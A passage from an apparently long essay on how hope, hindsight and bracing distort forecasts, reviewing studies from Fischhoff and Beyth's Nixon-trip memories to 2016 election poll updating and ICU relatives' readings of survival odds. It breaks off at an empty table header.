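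They also said that they imagined future events more fully than they relived past ones, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in feeling. Yet they expected future emotions to be only slightly more intense than they remembered past ones being, and this difference was only occasionally significant. People felt more strongly when looking forward to Thanksgiving than when looking back on it, but they did not forecast a much more intense day. This is a reason not to treat strong feelings about an event as evidence of a distorted forecast.

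Chin and Feldman repeated this research in 2025. FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the menstruation study as a success and the Thanksgiving and holiday studies as partial successes. The difference in feeling therefore looks real for some events and less reliable for others. It also applies to past and future events that are equally far from the present. People feel more strongly about something three days ahead than three weeks ahead, according to a University of Colorado Boulder (2025) article on Van Boven's work. A patient could well feel less strongly about a kidney that might arrive in ten years than about a transplant that failed last month.

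In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) studied money rather than feelings. They asked people to imagine five hours of dull data entry and name a fair payment. People who imagined doing the work in a month's time asked for $125.04 on average, while those who imagined having done it a month ago asked for $62.20. Fernandes (2018) reports their other results in the paper *Is the future more valuable than the past?* People chose a 37% more expensive bottle of wine to thank a friend for a holiday home they had yet to use than for one they had already used, and awarded an accident victim 42% more for future suffering than for past suffering.

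Both groups gave similar answers about how hard the work would be or had been, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Explains why the Future is More Important than the Past*. The researchers also questioned people just before or just after a real winter break, and those with the break still ahead would pay more to extend it. The comparison is weaker than it seems because nobody can extend a holiday that has ended.

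When the same person priced both the past and the future event, the gap disappeared. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson took this to mean that people consider the difference irrational once they notice it. If they are right, a patient could guard against the difference by asking herself what she would think of the same event if it had happened equally long ago.

Later studies have mostly failed to find the gap in money, however. El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, closely repeated two of the 2008 studies and found no support for it, even after removing extreme answers. Caruso himself, working with Latham and Miller, did not find it again in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* They asked 856 people the data-entry question about themselves, a friend or a stranger. Half first imagined the work in detail, including the smells and sounds of the office,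 while the others did maths problems. Neither group asked for significantly more money for future work than for past work. People who had imagined the office asked for less for future work than people who had done the maths, although vivid imagining was supposed to make the future matter more.

Burns and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in one of their tasks, where adults valued past events more than future ones, although the same research showed stronger feelings about the future from about the age of six. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate, in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, varied the size and timing of payoffs and modelled systematic reversals. The doubling of the price for data entry is therefore a poor guide to how much more people care about the future. The evidence on feelings is better, but it concerns how strongly people want or dread things,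 and a stronger wish does not necessarily produce a higher estimate.

### What students remembered predicting

Once people know how an event turned out, hindsight bias can affect their view of the event and their memory of what they expected. The classic study of the effect on memory concerns President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, gave students at two Israeli universities 15 possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100%. They did not know that anyone would ask about their answers again.

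Two weeks after making their predictions, or several months later in some groups, the students filled in the same questionnaire and tried to repeat their original probabilities. If they had forgotten one, they gave the probability they thought they would have given just before the trip. Then they marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

For each student, Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many remembered figures had moved towards what the student now believed and how many had moved away. The figures had moved mostly towards it for about two-thirds of students, compared with the half expected if the errors had been random. The share was about three-quarters for outcomes that students believed had happened, and 57%, which chance could explain, for outcomes they believed had not happened. The bias seemed to be more common after a longer delay. For outcomes believed to have happened, 67%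 of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months, a difference of borderline significance.

The researchers also fitted lines to the typical remembered figure for each original figure. Values read off those lines show roughly how large the distortion was.

| Original forecast | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical memory if the student believed it happened | 61% | 69% | 76% | 84% |
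| Typical memory if the student believed it did not | 20% | 32% | 45% | 57% |

The 61% is the least reliable figure, because few of the outcomes that students had thought unlikely happened. Even so, a student who had given an outcome a 40% chance would typically remember thinking it more likely than not if it happened, and clearly unlikely if it did not.

The original forecasts were well calibrated overall, except for the outcomes students had rated least likely. Students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had called impossible had occurred, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. These surprises were a reason to be less certain next time. Most of them were missing from the remembered forecasts, in which hardly any outcome that students recalled putting below 30% had occurred.

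Fischhoff and Beyth thought this could stop people from learning. A person might give an event a 30% chance, see it happen and later remember having said 50%. If she then resolves to prepare for anything she puts at 50%, she will be unprepared again the next time an event she puts at 30% happens.

The students had some excuse, because either trip might have been cancelled, and afterwards it was easy to forget that this possibility had lowered the chances of every outcome. People may also be unable to set aside what they know even when they try. In an earlier experiment, Fischhoff told participants how events had turned out and asked them to answer as if they did not know. Their answers were closer to those of people who knew the outcome than to those of people who did not.

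Fischhoff and Beyth did not measure which outcomes the students hoped for. Students in Israel presumably cared more about one outcome, the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to Nixon, than about a space programme. The study therefore cannot separate students who remembered what suited them from students who remembered what fitted the facts.

### Hindsight without a wish, and with one

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies of hindsight bias in 1991. The average correlation between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely was 0.17. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 on the scale of g and d. Guilbault and colleagues found a gap of about 0.39 in a 2004 meta-analysis.

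By comparison, the effect of hope on likelihood judgements was 0.01 in games of chance and 0.20 in contests and markets. Hope had a comparable effect only when people had to name an outcome, as the odds ratio of 2.26 in card games converts to about 0.45. These averages come from very different tasks, so they can be compared only roughly. But knowing the result seems to distort estimates of how likely an event was at least as much as wanting a result distorts likelihood estimates beforehand.

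Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that the causes of the bias were probably more cognitive than motivational. The bias was smaller when people knew the subject well. It was larger for events that had happened than for events that had not, as it was among Fischhoff and Beyth's students. A desire to look clever would not obviously make the bias larger for events that had happened, since correctly ruling something out is as impressive as correctly expecting it. Fischhoff and Beyth's explanation does not involve desire either. In their account, people make sense of an outcome by noticing the facts that led to it and forgetting the rest, and when they try to recover their earlier state of mind, they only partly succeed.

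Wishes can still matter in particular cases. In a 2001 paper whose title begins "I never had a chance", Orit Tykocinski proposed that disappointed people lower their estimate of the odds of success after the event, because a loss hurts less if it seems inevitable. She called this retroactive pessimism, and reported that people saw a failure as more inevitable when it was more disappointing. Ordinary hindsight bias cannot easily explain that, because people know the outcome equally well whether the loss is large or small.

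Retroactive pessimism could hide earlier wishful thinking. Suppose the woman on dialysis gave a kidney trial a 50% chance of succeeding when the evidence supported 30%. The trial fails, and she consoles herself that it was always hopeless and that she never put its chances above 20%. Anyone who relied on her memory would miss her original overestimate, and so would she when the next trial is announced.

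Disappointment does not always have this effect. In Mark and Mellor (1991), workers who had lost their jobs in a company's layoffs found the layoffs less foreseeable than people in the surrounding community did. Louie (1999) had students decide whether to buy a company's shares and then told them how the shares had done. The students showed hindsight bias only when their decision had turned out well. If people might have prepared for a loss or avoided it, calling it inevitable raises the question of why they did nothing, so it is more comforting to say that nobody could have known. A patient who had no influence over a trial has no such reason to call its result unforeseeable. Because motives can either strengthen or weaken hindsight bias, their effects may partly cancel out in an average of 122 studies. Motivation could therefore have a large effect on a particular person even though its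 role in that average was small.

### Hopes that fall before the news

People can also become pessimistic before they learn an outcome, as they brace for bad news. In a 1996 study, Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez asked students at several points to predict their score on an exam. A month before the exam, the students were too optimistic. After taking it they were more realistic, and moments before receiving their marks they predicted lower scores than they had earned.

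The last part of that decline is the most useful here because it comes after the exam. Once a student has handed in her paper, she can no longer work harder, and she learns little more about how she did while she waits for her mark, yet her expectation still falls. So people can still hope for a good result after the event has happened, and their expectations can still change. The change seems to depend on how soon they will find out the result.

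Bracing complicates any comparison of judgements before and after an event. The woman may give a trial a 50% chance of success a year before it reports and a 20% chance in the waiting room, even if she has learned nothing in between. If the trial then succeeds and she remembers having said 50%, she looks biased by hindsight when her memory is compared with the 20% forecast, but accurate when it is compared with the earlier one. In the Nixon study, some groups made predictions about the Soviet trip on its eve and others three months earlier, but the students had little reason to brace because diplomatic news was less personal than an exam mark.

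### What a known outcome settles

A known outcome does remove one source of error. Once the woman learns that a hospital has transplanted a laboratory-grown kidney, she may be delighted, but she can no longer hope for it, so hope cannot raise her estimate of whether it happened. The outcome is also a better check on a forecast than any argument made beforehand. If she and her doctor disagreed about whether the transplant would happen by the end of 2036, they can look up the answer in 2037.

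Even that check depends on people agreeing about what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth's students often disagreed with one another, and with usually reliable press reports, about which outcomes had occurred, even though Nixon's visits were among the most heavily reported events of the year. People could argue far more about whether a kidney partly grown in a laboratory counts as "laboratory-grown", and those who had staked something on the forecast would have a motive to do so.

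It is harder to judge whether the forecast was reasonable at the time. The outcome is relevant, so a fair judge should give it some weight. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls, from which someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Two of the first four draws are red and two are blue, so the chance of blue on the next draw looks like 50%. The next ball is blue, which is a reason to raise the estimated share of blue balls in the urn somewhat. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the best estimate rises from 50% to 57%.

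But it would be wrong to say that the person who said 50% should have said 57%, because she had not seen the fifth ball. With an urn, anyone can calculate how much to revise the estimate, and can keep the revised estimate separate from what it was reasonable to say earlier. There is no such formula for a medical trial or an election, and learning the result improves a person's understanding of the event but distorts her view of what others could have known. After the event, hope affects judgement less and hindsight affects it more, so people are probably better able than before to judge neutrally whether something happened, but less able to judge how likely it was.

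A written forecast helps with part of this. If the woman wrote down 50% and her reasons in 2026, neither hindsight nor disappointment can change the figure, and she can score it. She will still find it hard to judge whether her reasons were good, because she will know which ones mattered. A better test would be to show them to someone who does not know the result, while she can still find such a person.

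### Imagining that it has already happened

Some researchers have tried to gain the advantages of hindsight before an event happens. In prospective hindsight, a person imagines that a future event has already happened and explains why. The woman might imagine that it is 2036 and no hospital has transplanted a laboratory-grown kidney, then explain the failure. She treats the failure as a fact rather than asking what might go wrong.

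Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) tested whether people explain an event more fully because they are looking back on it or because they are certain of its outcome. They asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, and presented the outcome as either certain or merely possible. When the outcome was certain, people wrote longer explanations with more concrete episodes, while the past or future setting mattered little. As with the hidden die, people's judgements depended on what they believed they knew.

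The study is better known for a stronger claim, made by the psychologist Gary Klein in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington examined the number and kinds of reasons people gave. They had no later outcomes to check the reasons against, and more reasons do not necessarily make a better forecast.

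In an experiment published in 1978, John Carroll asked people before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. A patient who imagines having a new kidney in 2036, and explains in detail how she got it, may therefore end up more hopeful than the evidence justifies.

In Klein's own method, the premortem, a team instead imagines before a project starts that the project has failed badly, and each member writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing pros and cons or simply criticising it. This is probably an improvement for a team that is overconfident in its plan, but the exercise would also lower the confidence of someone who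 had judged the plan correctly. If the evidence supports 30% and hope has raised the woman's estimate to 50%, imagining failure may bring her closer to 30%. If she is already bracing for bad news and says 15%, it will probably move her further from 30%.

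## Voters shown polls in the 2016 United States election

Many voters care far more about who becomes president than a student cares about a marked card or a toy car, so researchers can use elections to study strong hopes. Records of voters' forecasts go back to Hayes's study of the 1932 race. In the presidential elections that Granberg and Brent studied, up to 1980, about four in five voters expected their preferred candidate to win.

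### Nine voters in ten

*Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times*, a preprint that uses surveys from 1980 onwards, reports that nine in ten partisans now expect their own candidate to win the presidential race. This share is sharply higher than two decades ago, and the preprint links much of the rise to growing hatred of the other party. In Bright Line Watch's *America Confronts the State of Its Politics in 2024* (2024), a survey of 2,750 Americans a few weeks before the vote, 90% of Democrats expected Kamala Harris to win and 87% of Republicans expected Donald Trump to win. More than a quarter of the Democrats and well over a third of the Republicans thought the race would not be close. Across the whole sample, 52% expected Harris to win and 48% expected Trump to win, which fitted the toss-up that forecasters were projecting, because the two parties' leanings cancelled out.

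Democrats and Republicans disagree less when they give probabilities. In Polarization Research Lab's *Path to 2024* (2024), the median Democrat gave Harris a 65% chance and Trump 46%, while the median Republican gave Trump 70% and Harris 40%. Each pair adds to about 110%, so some people must have overstated both candidates' chances. Comparing the parties' figures for the same candidate avoids most of that problem and leaves a gap of about 25 points. A gap of that size is compatible with nine in ten naming their own candidate, since someone who gives Harris a 55% chance can reasonably name her as the winner.

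In *Political Polarization and Expected Economic Outcomes*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020) surveyed more than 5,000 Americans two weeks before the 2020 election. On average, Republicans gave Trump a 76% chance of winning, and Democrats gave Joe Biden 74%. More than one in five Republicans were 100% certain that Trump would win, a forecast that earned the worst possible Brier score when Biden won. Almost 15% of Democrats were certain of a Biden victory. They earned a perfect score, but partly by luck, because nobody could justifiably have ruled out a Trump win.

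Delavande and Manski found large differences between people's forecasts, and these differences closely followed people's preferences. This is odd, because everyone can read the same polls. Delavande and Manski point out that most citizens have little private information about a candidate's prospects, so one might expect their forecasts to be similar, or at least not to vary systematically.

Like any link between preference and expectation, these figures do not show that hope caused the forecasts. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, a panel study by Krizan, Miller and Johar, came closer by recruiting young voters who had not yet committed to a candidate and questioning them four times during the last month of the campaign. But the researchers did not control what the voters read between rounds, so the study cannot show how a voter responds to a particular piece of news.

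### Separating hope from expectation

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, showed voters a poll and measured how much it changed their forecasts. They wanted to distinguish desirability bias from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two are hard to separate among ordinary voters. If a voter both wants and expects Clinton to win, a poll favouring Clinton is good news and also confirms the voter's belief, so either bias could lead the voter to accept it.

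The 2016 election made it possible to separate the effects of hope and belief, because many people who wanted Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to beat him. For them, a poll that favoured Trump matched their hopes but contradicted their belief, and a poll that favoured Clinton did the reverse.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then recruited 900 Americans online. The survey ran in September 2016, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Participants chose the candidate they wanted, then moved a slider towards the name of the candidate they believed would win, placing it closer the more confident they were. The slider ran from 0 for Clinton to 100 for Trump, but participants could not see the numbers. The survey ended immediately for anyone who wanted neither candidate or left the slider exactly in the middle.

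Tappin and colleagues deliberately recruited roughly equal numbers of people who expected the outcome they hoped for and people who expected the other outcome. They excluded participants who failed an attention check, admitted to careless answers or changed their forecasts by extreme amounts, which left 811. The table shows how the two polls related to each group's hopes and expectations.

| Group | Number | Poll favouring Trump | Poll favouring Clinton |
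|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and expected Trump | 127 | Welcome, expected | Unwelcome, unexpected |
| Wanted and expected Clinton | 279 | Unwelcome, unexpected | Welcome, expected |
| Wanted Trump, expected Clinton | 314 | Welcome, unexpected | Unwelcome, expected |
| Wanted Clinton, expected Trump | 91 | Unwelcome, expected | Welcome, unexpected |

After an unrelated questionnaire, participants read a short passage about national polls, with a bar graph. The passage, chosen at random, emphasised either that Trump was likely to win or that Clinton was. Real polls were close enough to make either version believable. Participants then answered a few questions about how they followed the polls, and set the slider again.

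The researchers scored updating as the distance the slider moved, counting movement towards the poll as positive and away from it as negative. Suppose a participant starts at 70, leaning towards Trump, and reads that Clinton is likely to win. If she moves to 62, she scores 8, and if she moves to 75, she scores −5.

### Welcome polls moved people further

Participants updated more when the poll favoured the candidate they wanted. This factor accounted for about 4% of the variation in updating, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. That is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.4, a small to medium difference. The pattern held after adjusting for how closely participants said they had been following the polls.

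The main analysis showed no sign of confirmation bias. Participants moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectations than towards polls that confirmed them, and this difference was larger than the one between welcome and unwelcome polls. The limits of the slider could explain this result, because a participant who was already certain of a Clinton win had no room to become more certain but could move a long way after bad news for Clinton.

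A perfect reasoner would show some of this pattern even with room left on the slider. Suppose someone gives Clinton a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1. A poll that should double those odds raises the forecast to 18 to 1, or 95%. An equally strong poll favoring Trump halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The forecast moves 5 points in one direction and 8 in the other, so raw slider points cannot show that people gave too much weight to polls that contradicted them.

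To deal with the problem, Tappin and colleagues dropped everyone whose first answer was more than 25 points from the middle, which left 370 people. The median movement was now 2.0 points after contradicting polls and 1.8 after confirming ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Welcome polls still moved people more than unwelcome ones, by a median of 3.1 points against 0.7. These movements are small on a 100-point scale, and individuals varied a great deal, but the gap between welcome and unwelcome polls is far larger than chance would produce.

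The researchers also looked at the 189 people whose first answers were within 12.5 points of the middle. Because this group was small, they used its averages and spread to generate 2,000 simulated scores and analysed those instead. Welcome polls again had more effect, but this result adds very little because generating more scores can make a difference look statistically secure without adding any information about voters.

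Trump's supporters at first seemed more biased than Clinton's, but the two groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers removed the most confident participants. Many of Clinton's supporters had been almost certain she would win, so polls in her favour could hardly make them more confident.

People were randomly assigned a poll to read, but not a candidate to hope for. The comparison still has some of the strength of a full experiment, because whether each person read a welcome or an unwelcome poll was random. The welcome poll was expected by people who thought their preferred candidate would win, and a surprise to those who thought their candidate would lose. Averaging the difference between welcome and unwelcome polls across these two groups cancels out the effect of surprise, provided that surprise affected both groups equally. It probably did not, because people who expected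 their own candidate to win were often nearly certain, which left welcome polls no room to raise their confidence. But that would have made the bias look smaller.

### How a discount accumulates

Even a difference of two or three slider points after one poll could matter a good deal if voters treat every poll the same way.

Suppose a voter gives her candidate a 50% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 1. She then reads two equally informative polls, one that should double those odds and one that should halve them. Together they should leave her estimate unchanged, because 1 × 2 × ½ = 1.

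She might instead give the unwelcome poll only half its proper weight. Weights apply naturally to the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplying into adding. The welcome poll adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The unwelcome one should subtract 0.69, but she subtracts only 0.35. The total is 0.35, or odds of 1.41 to 1, so her forecast rises from 50% to about 59% even though the evidence was balanced.

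Each further pair of polls multiplies the odds by 1.41. The table shows her forecast after several pairs, first if she gives unwelcome polls half weight and then if she gives them nine-tenths weight.

| Balanced pairs of polls read | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome polls get half weight | 59% | 74% | 85% | 97% |
| Unwelcome polls get nine-tenths weight | 52% | 55% | 59% | 67% |

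After ten pairs of polls, with the unwelcome poll in each pair given half weight, she puts her candidate's chance of winning at 97%. A supporter of the other candidate who reads the same twenty polls and makes the opposite mistake puts that chance at 3%. Neither has avoided or misremembered unwelcome news. If she discounted the unwelcome polls by only a tenth, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with one poll, her forecast would still be 67%.

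The bias can also cancel out bad news completely. If two in every three polls are unwelcome and a voter gives those half as much weight as the others, the evidence seems balanced to her, and her estimate of her candidate's chance of winning stays at 50% even though the candidate is losing.

The example makes two assumptions that exaggerate the effect. It treats every poll as independent evidence, but real polls in the same campaign share many of their errors, so the tenth should move a sensible reader much less than the first. It also assumes that the discount stays the same throughout the campaign, which a survey done in one afternoon cannot test.

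Giving less weight to an unwelcome poll is not always a mistake. A voter may know that a pollster has a poor record, or that its last three polls overstated support for the other party. Borghi and Shankar's *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* summarises a broader defence of wishful updating by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), who propose that people gain information from feeling better or worse than they expected to, and that adjusting beliefs in the direction of one's desires can then follow the ordinary rules of probability. This might explain how wishful updating arises in an otherwise rational mind, but it does not make the resulting forecast accurate, because one voter's dismay at a poll does not indicate how millions of other people will vote.

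### Partisans who would not move

The closest later test of how voters respond to polls produced a different result. In a 2020 survey, Coibion and colleagues randomly divided respondents into five groups. One group read nothing. Another read that Fox News had recently reported Biden leading Trump by 53% to 43%. Two more read that he led by 54% to 42%, with the figures attributed to MSNBC for one group and ABC for the other. The last group read the ABC figures and an explanation that, given the margin of error, Biden's lead might be as large as 19 points or as small as 5.

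All the polls favoured Biden, but on average neither Democrats nor Republicans changed their forecasts noticeably after seeing them, whichever channel the figures came from. If people accept welcome polls more readily, Democrats should have changed their forecasts more than Republicans. Only independents and people who had not been confident to begin with responded much.

Coibion and colleagues argue that rational people behave this way when they are already confident, because they give little weight to new evidence. Some respondents gave forecasts of 100%, which no finite odds ratio can change. But the average Republican gave Trump a 76% chance of winning. A poll that should halve the odds would lower that to 61%, or to 69% if she gave it half weight. If the poll had no effect, she must have thought it gave her almost no new information. She may have distrusted it or already known about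 Biden's lead, which had been in the news for months.

This result limits what one can conclude from the 2016 experiment, but does not contradict it. The researchers selected the 2016 participants so that half expected their preferred candidate to lose, whereas only about one voter in ten expects this in today's elections. The participants also read a passage emphasising that one candidate was likely to win, which is a stronger message than one pair of percentages. The 2016 bias may therefore be typical of voters who are still open to persuasion, whereas most partisans seem to have made up their minds by late October.

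In the 2020 survey, people who followed the election closely disagreed more about the outcome than those who paid little attention. Half of Republicans preferred Fox News to other television channels, compared with 17% of Democrats, while 40% of Democrats preferred CNN, compared with 23% of Republicans. Coibion and colleagues suspect that these sources explain part of the disagreement, and that living among people of the same party may explain more of it. Tappin told PsyPost that his own study had not examined how people search for or evaluate information, and that both surely contribute to polarisation. Hope may well influence which channel a person watches, but habit, family and neighbourhood do too.

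Explaining the margin of error changed people's forecasts more than showing the figures alone, and moved them towards 50–50. Coibion and colleagues recommend that news reports emphasise this uncertainty. Doing so would probably restrain people who are certain of victory, but it may mislead others. A national lead that is very likely to be between 5 and 19 points is not evidence of an even race, although presidents win by states. Some readers perhaps took "uncertain" to mean that both candidates were equally likely to win.

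### Do people learn more from good news in general?

The 2016 result would be more convincing if it were one case of a general rule. Sharot, Korn and Dolan proposed such a rule in 2011, when they reported that people revise their beliefs about their own futures more after good news than after bad. If they do, people could remain overoptimistic no matter how much they learned. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the experiments show that people revise their beliefs this way.

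In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) used an extended version of the 2011 task. They asked 32 people about 80 unpleasant events, such as having their home burgled. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was to happen to them and to an average person. They then saw the actual rate for people like them, and later made both estimates again. A rate lower than the participant's own estimate counted as good news. Participants lowered their estimates after good news more than they raised them after bad news, although they remembered both kinds of rate equally well.

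Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern is a statistical artefact, because perfectly rational people could produce it. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as news. Suppose 30% of people suffer a burglary, and a student who already knows this puts her own risk at 15% because she lives on the fourth floor. When she is shown the 30% figure, the experimenter records it as bad news because it is higher than her estimate. But the figure is not new to her, so she rightly keeps her estimate the same and appears to be ignoring a warning.

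Another student thinks the average risk is 50% and puts his own at 40% because he has a good lock. When he learns that the average is 30%, he should lower his estimate to about 22% if he allows for his lock as he did before. He is scored as updating by 18 points after good news, and she is scored as not updating after bad news, though neither has made a mistake. Someone who knows the average and puts her own risk higher would balance the first student, but such people are less common. In Garrett and Sharot's experiment, 84% of participants rated their own risks lower, on average, than other people's.

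Garrett and Sharot had anticipated some of this. They also sorted the news by whether the true rate was better or worse than the participant's estimate for the average person, which rules out cases like the student on the fourth floor. People still updated their estimates more after good news about their own risks. In half of the trials, they asked for the chance that an event would *not* happen, in case people handle low numbers differently from high ones. They replied to Shah and colleagues in 2017 with three further tests and maintained that the bias persisted.

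Their 2014 experiment has other weaknesses. It was small, and they excluded six more people whose questionnaires suggested depression, because earlier work had found no such bias in depressed people. The result may therefore describe cheerful young adults better than people in general. Sorting the news differently also does not show how much each person should have revised her estimate, which depends on what she knows about herself. Shah and colleagues compared people's revisions with that standard in five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

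Participants in the 2014 experiment also revised their estimates for the average person, a less famous part of the study that is more relevant to forecasts of public events. The good-news bias in these estimates disappeared once Garrett and Sharot sorted the news by the same estimates and allowed for other differences, chiefly that people had received more good news than bad. So even the bias's defenders did not find it reliably in beliefs about the population. An election result is also a fact about the population, though voters presumably care more about who wins than about the national burglary rate.

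A similar criticism applies to older research in which people compare their own risks with the average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, imagine people who know their futures perfectly and rate their risk of lung cancer from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). About 6% will get the disease and answer +3. The other 94%, who will never get it, answer only −1. The average is (0.06 × 3) + (0.94 × −1) = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism although every answer is correct. When Harris and colleagues controlled for such artefacts in five studies, they found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people rated severe outcomes as more likely than neutral ones.

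In 2022, Burton and colleagues ran the updating task with neutral events, which people neither want nor dread, and still found lopsided updating. Hope cannot have caused it, because no figure about a neutral event is good or bad news. Lopsided updating alone is therefore not enough to show that hope biases people's judgement. A researcher would have to show that updating is more lopsided for dreaded events than for neutral ones that are equally common. People may still treat good and bad news about cancer differently, since a real bias could add to the artefact.

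Other experiments avoid the problem of personal risk. Garrett and Sharot describe work by Eil and Rao, who told people how they ranked for intelligence and attractiveness. People revised their beliefs more after flattering information than after unflattering news. Tappin and colleagues cite this work as another case in which desirability bias appeared and confirmation bias largely did not.

### What the criticisms mean for the election study

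Most objections to the life-event task do not apply to the 2016 experiment. Tappin and colleagues asked participants who they wanted to win, so they did not have to infer from someone's estimate whether a poll was good news for that person. Everyone was judging the same election result, whereas in the life-event task the student on the fourth floor has her own risk of burglary. Participants were not judging dozens of rare misfortunes either, so there was no large majority who were right to think themselves safer than average.

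The limits of the scale matter, as the near-certain voters showed, but the difference between welcome and unwelcome polls remained when the researchers excluded those voters. The lack of a rational standard is a more serious problem, because nobody measured how reliable each participant thought the poll was. Someone who wanted Trump to win may have discounted a Clinton lead because she had heard for months that pollsters were missing his voters. If she believed this before she read the poll, her information explains the discount, even if her hopes had originally led her to that information.

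It can also be hard to know what people want. Tappin and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people who firmly believed in man-made climate change updated their beliefs more after learning that temperatures would rise *faster* than expected. Activists may want to be proved right, even by bad news. Tappin and colleagues find it hard to imagine voters having a similar stake in their own candidate's defeat. But someone who has spent months telling friends that the election is rigged could take some satisfaction in a poll that shows her candidate losing. Such voters would make the measured bias smaller, because they would accept polls that the researchers had classed as unwelcome.

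Burton and colleagues' experiment had no neutral group. The survey turned away everyone who wanted neither candidate, so it could not measure how far the same passage moves a reader who does not care who wins. The experiment shows that welcome polls moved people more than unwelcome ones, but it cannot show whether partisans were too easily convinced by good news, too resistant to bad news, or both. The half-weight example assumes that they were too resistant to bad news but not too easily convinced by good news. A researcher could check this in the next election by letting indifferent voters finish the survey, and could ask everyone how far they trust the pollster before revealing who is ahead.

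## Patients and families told a medical prognosis

Researchers in intensive care units have asked patients' relatives both what they think the doctor expects and what they expect themselves. They were trying to distinguish people who misunderstand a forecast from people who understand it but do not believe it, which the 2016 election experiment could not do. Patients on a ventilator usually cannot speak for themselves, so a relative or friend, whom doctors call a surrogate, helps decide whether to continue life support. That decision depends heavily on the patient's chance of survival, and few people hope more strongly for a particular outcome than a surrogate does.

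### What relatives take "5%" to mean

Zier, Sottile and colleagues (2012), in *Surrogate Decision Makers’ Interpretation of Prognostic Information*, surveyed 80 surrogates in intensive care units at three San Francisco hospitals. Each surrogate read 16 statements of the kind doctors make and marked on a scale from 0 to 100% what chance of survival each statement expressed. Some statements were vague ("He probably will not survive"), some were absolute ("He will definitely survive"), and three included a numerical chance of survival (90%, 50% or 5%). The researchers told the surrogates that the statements were hypothetical and did not concern their own relatives.

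Only 12 of the 80 relatives marked all three numbers accurately, even though the statements gave those numbers, according to MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*. The relatives had little trouble with the good prognosis. Their median reading of "90%" was 90%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 90% to 95%. But their median reading of "5%" was 15%, and about a quarter of them put it at 40% or higher. Medical Xpress' *Family members of ICU patients too optimistic when faced with grim prognoses* (2012) adds that 40% of relatives read the 50% chance as better than stated, and nearly two-thirds did so with the 5% chance.

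Some of the error at 5% may have nothing to do with hope. The scale was marked only every 10 percentage points, and a careless answer could be up to 95 points too high but at most 5 too low. The answers to "50%" are harder to explain this way, because a careless answer there could as easily be too low as too high. MDedge reports that nobody read any of the three numbers more pessimistically than stated.

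Distrust of doctors doesn't explain the results well either. Some relatives said in interviews that doctors could never predict survival accurately, but according to MDedge, Zier and colleagues replied that such doubts would make people's answers vary at random. Someone who distrusts medical forecasts should also doubt the good ones, but the relatives took "90%" at face value.

The researchers interviewed 15 people whose answers had become more optimistic as the prognosis worsened. Seven had not noticed this, were surprised to hear it and could not explain it. Others said they expressed optimism as long as there was any hope, or that they ignored the numbers and relied on the general feeling the doctor conveyed. One said, "We are talking about my father in this case, not just any patient", although the researchers had told everyone that the questions were not about their own relative.

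That remark suggests that hope for a real patient affected how people read a statement about an imaginary one. But the study had no comparison group. People in a dentist's waiting room might also read "5%" as 15%, and then hope would not be needed to explain the relatives' answers. Based on the interviews, hope was probably part of the cause, but they don't show how much it contributed.

### Misunderstanding the doctor or disagreeing

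For *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016) recruited 229 surrogates and 99 doctors of 174 patients in four intensive care units in San Francisco. On a patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay. Within an hour, the surrogate answered the same question without seeing the doctor's answer, then guessed what the doctor had said.

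Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of survival. The patient's daughter, who is the surrogate decision-maker, thinks the doctor would say 45%, and her own estimate is 60%. She has misunderstood the doctor by 15 points and knowingly disagrees by another 15. White and colleagues counted a gap of 20 points or more between the doctor's and surrogate's estimates as discordance, and found it in 122 of the 229 cases (53%). The surrogate was more optimistic than the doctor in 98 of those cases and more pessimistic in 24.

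White, Carson and colleagues (2019), in *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations*, repeated the exercise in 12 US intensive care units. Of 245 surrogates, 109 (45%) were at least 20 points more optimistic than the doctor. The table breaks down the cases of discordance in each study, but only the 2016 column includes pessimists.

| Source of the gap | 2016 study | 2019 study |
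|---|---|---|
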